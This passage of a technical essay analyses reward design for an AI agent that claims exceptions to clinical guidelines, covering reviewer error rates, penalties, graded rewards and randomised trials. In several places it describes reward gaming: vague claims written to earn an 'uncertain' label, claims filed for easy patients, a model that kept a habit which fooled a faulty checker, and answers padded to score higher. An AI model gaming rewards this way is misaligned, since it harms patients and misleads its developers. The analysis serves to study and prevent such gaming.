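The reviewer also flags justified claims, at a rate *f* of 10% in the example. A justified claim therefore has a probability *qf* of losing *b* and incurring *P*. At the threshold, *b* + *P* equals *b*/(*qs*), so the expected cost is

*qf* × *b*/(*qs*) = (*f*/*s*)*b*.

This comes to 0.125*b*, so an honest claim earns 0.875*b* on average instead of *b*. The audit share cancels out, so auditing more claims and lowering the penalty to match doesn't reduce the average loss, but it does spread the loss more evenly. With 10% of claims audited, one justified claim in 100 loses 12.5*b*, whereas with all of them audited, one in ten loses 1.25*b*. Rare, large penalties make the reward noisier, which slows learning.

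The formula also shows that penalties stop working if the reviewer flags good claims as often as bad ones. In that case, *f*/*s* is 1, *J* is zero, and honest claims earn nothing.

A false-flag rate of 10% is an average over easy and hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split on only 1.9% of cases when the replies had almost unanimous approval, but on 38.5% when fewer than half the verdicts were favourable. Some of that difference is automatic, but reviewers probably wrongly flag more of the justified claims about borderline patients. The table shows what a justified claim is worth at several false-flag rates. The last column doubles the penalty, as a cautious developer might in case the catch rate is lower than it seems.

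| Justified claims wrongly flagged | Expected reward, penalty 11.5*b* | Expected reward, penalty 23*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88*b* | 0.76*b* |
| 20% | 0.75*b* | 0.52*b* |
| 40% | 0.50*b* | 0.04*b* |
| 60% | 0.25*b* | −0.44*b* |

With the doubled penalty, a justified claim about a borderline patient earns almost no reward at a false-flag rate of 40% and loses reward at 60%. The agent also can't be certain that its claim is justified. An unjustified claim now loses it 0.92*b* on average, so it gains from filing an ordinary claim only if it is at least 55% sure the claim is justified. For a borderline patient with a false-flag rate of 40%, it has to be 96% sure.

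An agent that is 90% sure such a patient is an exception would therefore follow the guideline, and the patient would get what is probably the wrong treatment. No reviewer would see the mistake, because there would be no claim to review. To find out whether this is happening, the developer also has to audit some decisions that followed the guideline.

Second opinions protect honest claims better than a smaller penalty does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a version for mathematics in which a second model rechecks answers that the main checker rejected. The researchers use these appeals to estimate how often the main checker is wrong and correct the training signal. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real checkers at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

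Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as the first, rereads the 122 flagged claims, and the agent is penalized only if both reviewers flag a claim. If they make mistakes independently, the second reviewer confirms 20 of the 25 correct flags and only about 10 of the 97 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the remaining flags are right, up from a fifth. The penalty threshold rises to 14.6*b* because two reviewers who must agree catch fewer bad claims, but the expected penalty for an honest claim falls from 0.125*b* to about 0.016*b*. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's wrong flags, the expected penalty is about 0.08*b*, still lower than with one reviewer.

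### Using labels that reviewers dispute

Suppose nine reviewers read a claim, and five call it justified and four unjustified. Under majority rule, the agent receives the full *b*, but it would have been penalised if one of the five had voted the other way. Several methods make the outcome less dependent on a single vote.

The developer could label the claim "uncertain" and give it no reward, but this can still discourage the answer. If training compares several answers to the same case, and the others earn *b*, an answer that earns zero is below average and becomes less likely. To stay neutral, the developer has to leave the disputed answer out of the comparison. The agent then learns nothing about disputed cases, which are often the ones where good judgement matters most.

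The agent might also learn to write vague claims, because missing facts make reviewers disagree and "uncertain" gets a higher reward than "unjustified". The developer could instead return claims with missing facts to the agent and reserve "uncertain" for claims that reviewers still dispute when the facts are complete.

Another option is to multiply *b* by the share of reviewers in favour, here 5/9, for a reward of about 0.56*b*. One changed vote then moves the reward by a ninth of *b*. This doesn't remove outcome bias, but it doesn't magnify it as a majority vote does.

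Some evidence for graded rewards comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned from majority votes among its own answers and from a checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using the checker to give some votes more weight improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using it to discard answers did harm. The votes all came from one model, so the result may not hold for panels of doctors.

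A verifier can also produce a graded reward by estimating the probability that a decision is right. GLEAN does this for diagnoses, and Zhang and colleagues report that its probabilities had about half the error of the best alternative. But they adjusted those probabilities using cases with known diagnoses, and exception claims have no comparable set of known answers.

The developer could also give a provisional reward now and correct it once outcomes are known. The correction should be based on a comparison of groups, not on how the individual patient fared. If a later study finds that patients with repeated falls do better on anticoagulants, the developer can take back the reward from every claim that relied on falls alone.

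By then the agent may have trained on the mistake for years. Egashira and colleagues tested a faster form of correction by replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the fault had only stopped the model from improving, using the perfect checker at every tenth training step was enough to get it learning again. When the fault had made accuracy collapse, they needed the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers. Corrections that arrive years late would probably do much less, so it is best to keep provisional rewards small when the agent gives a reason that nobody has yet studied.

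Finally, the reviewer can check the facts separately and give no reward if an essential one is false, however good the argument. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen if a grader adds up points instead. Researchers trained a small model on medical conversations with a reward that summed the points for separate criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria kept out of training.

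The researchers traced the loss to the reward. Naming one more specific item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the model recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of the method raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. A language model did all the scoring, so these results don't show how physicians would have judged the answers.

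The reward for an exception claim can depend first on whether the facts are confirmed, and then on the share of reviewers who accept the reasoning. If the scan report confirms the brain bleed and five of nine reviewers accept the reasoning, the claim earns 0.56*b*. If the scan shows no bleed, the claim earns nothing and incurs the penalty, even if all nine reviewers found the argument persuasive.

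### Randomising after the claim

All of these methods still rely on opinions about what would have happened under the guideline. The most direct test is to assign treatment at random after the agent has filed its claim and nobody can change it. If both treatments are acceptable and the patient consents, a computer randomly picks the guideline treatment or the deviation. Comparing outcomes between the two groups shows whether the agent's exceptions help on average.

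The order matters because the claim may contain information that the database lacks. According to Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud's *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026), Mats Stensrud and colleagues showed in 2024 how to use a decision maker's intended choice in this way. A doctor's intended choice reveals some of what the doctor noticed but nobody recorded. If researchers know how each treatment works for patients with a given record *and* a given intended choice, the best rule based on both is at least as good as either the doctor's own decisions or the best rule based on the record alone.

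Suppose a group of patients have identical records, and the agent files a claim for 20% of them after talking to them.

| | Share of patients | Deaths under the guideline | Deaths under the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files a claim | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Agent files no claim | 80% | 10% | 12% |

A trial that ignored the claims would show 10% mortality under the guideline and 11.2% under the deviation, which would support using the guideline for everyone. Deviating only when the agent files a claim lowers mortality to 9.6%. Claims can be useful even from an agent that is reliably wrong. Laurendeau and colleagues note that in some situations the best rule is to do the opposite of what the decision maker intended.

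They also explain why researchers rarely collect intended choices. People have little reason to state a choice they can't enforce, or even to think it through, and their answers may become less reliable after being overruled many times in a trial. Conventional trials that randomise patients at several successive decisions don't record these choices. One such trial, in 630 patients with chronic back pain, didn't record what the physicians would have recommended. For treatments with many decisions, Laurendeau and colleagues propose following the decision maker until switching to a calculated rule is expected to do better.

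An AI agent can state its intention every time, but a trial of its claims has to be large. Detecting a difference between 8% and 10% mortality takes about 3,200 patients in each group, if the researchers want an 80% chance of finding it and use the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

Suppose also that the agent files 1,000 claims a year and that half of those patients are eligible and consent. The trial would then take almost 13 years. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% would require about 430 patients per group and take less than two years.

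The agent's training has to stop during the trial, because a retrained agent would file different claims and the result might not apply to them. The result is also an average over every reason the agent gives. If claims about falls harm patients and claims about earlier bleeds help them, the effects may cancel out. Testing each reason separately would take about as many patients per reason as the original trial.

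Randomisation stops the agent from gaming the reward by filing claims for patients who would do well on any treatment, because such patients improve both groups' results equally. However, an agent rewarded according to the difference between the groups would gain whenever a patient in the guideline group did badly, so it should have no part in that group's care after randomisation.

### Patients whom nobody should randomise

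A doctor can offer randomisation only if informed clinicians would accept either treatment. The 82-year-old woman might qualify if she had fallen repeatedly and had a moderately high bleeding risk, and her clinicians were unsure which treatment was better. If she had bled into her brain last month and they agreed that an anticoagulant was too dangerous, randomising her would be wrong. Randomising her would be just as wrong if the agent's reason for the exception was plainly bad. The trial therefore can't test the clearest exceptions or the worst claims, and its result doesn't apply to either.

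The trial also can't test deviations based on the patient's own choice. If a patient understands the risks and doesn't want the drug, she shouldn't be randomly assigned to take it. Patients who take part need to know which treatment the agent recommended, that they may be randomly assigned a different one, and that they can leave at any time. Some will want the recommended treatment once they hear what it is, and they should be free to have it outside the trial.

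Patients in an emergency, or with advanced dementia, often can't consent for themselves. The rules for including them in research are strict, so the trial may provide little evidence about the frail people for whom doctors often claim exceptions. An independent committee should also monitor the results and stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse, even if that leaves the developer without the precise estimate it wanted.
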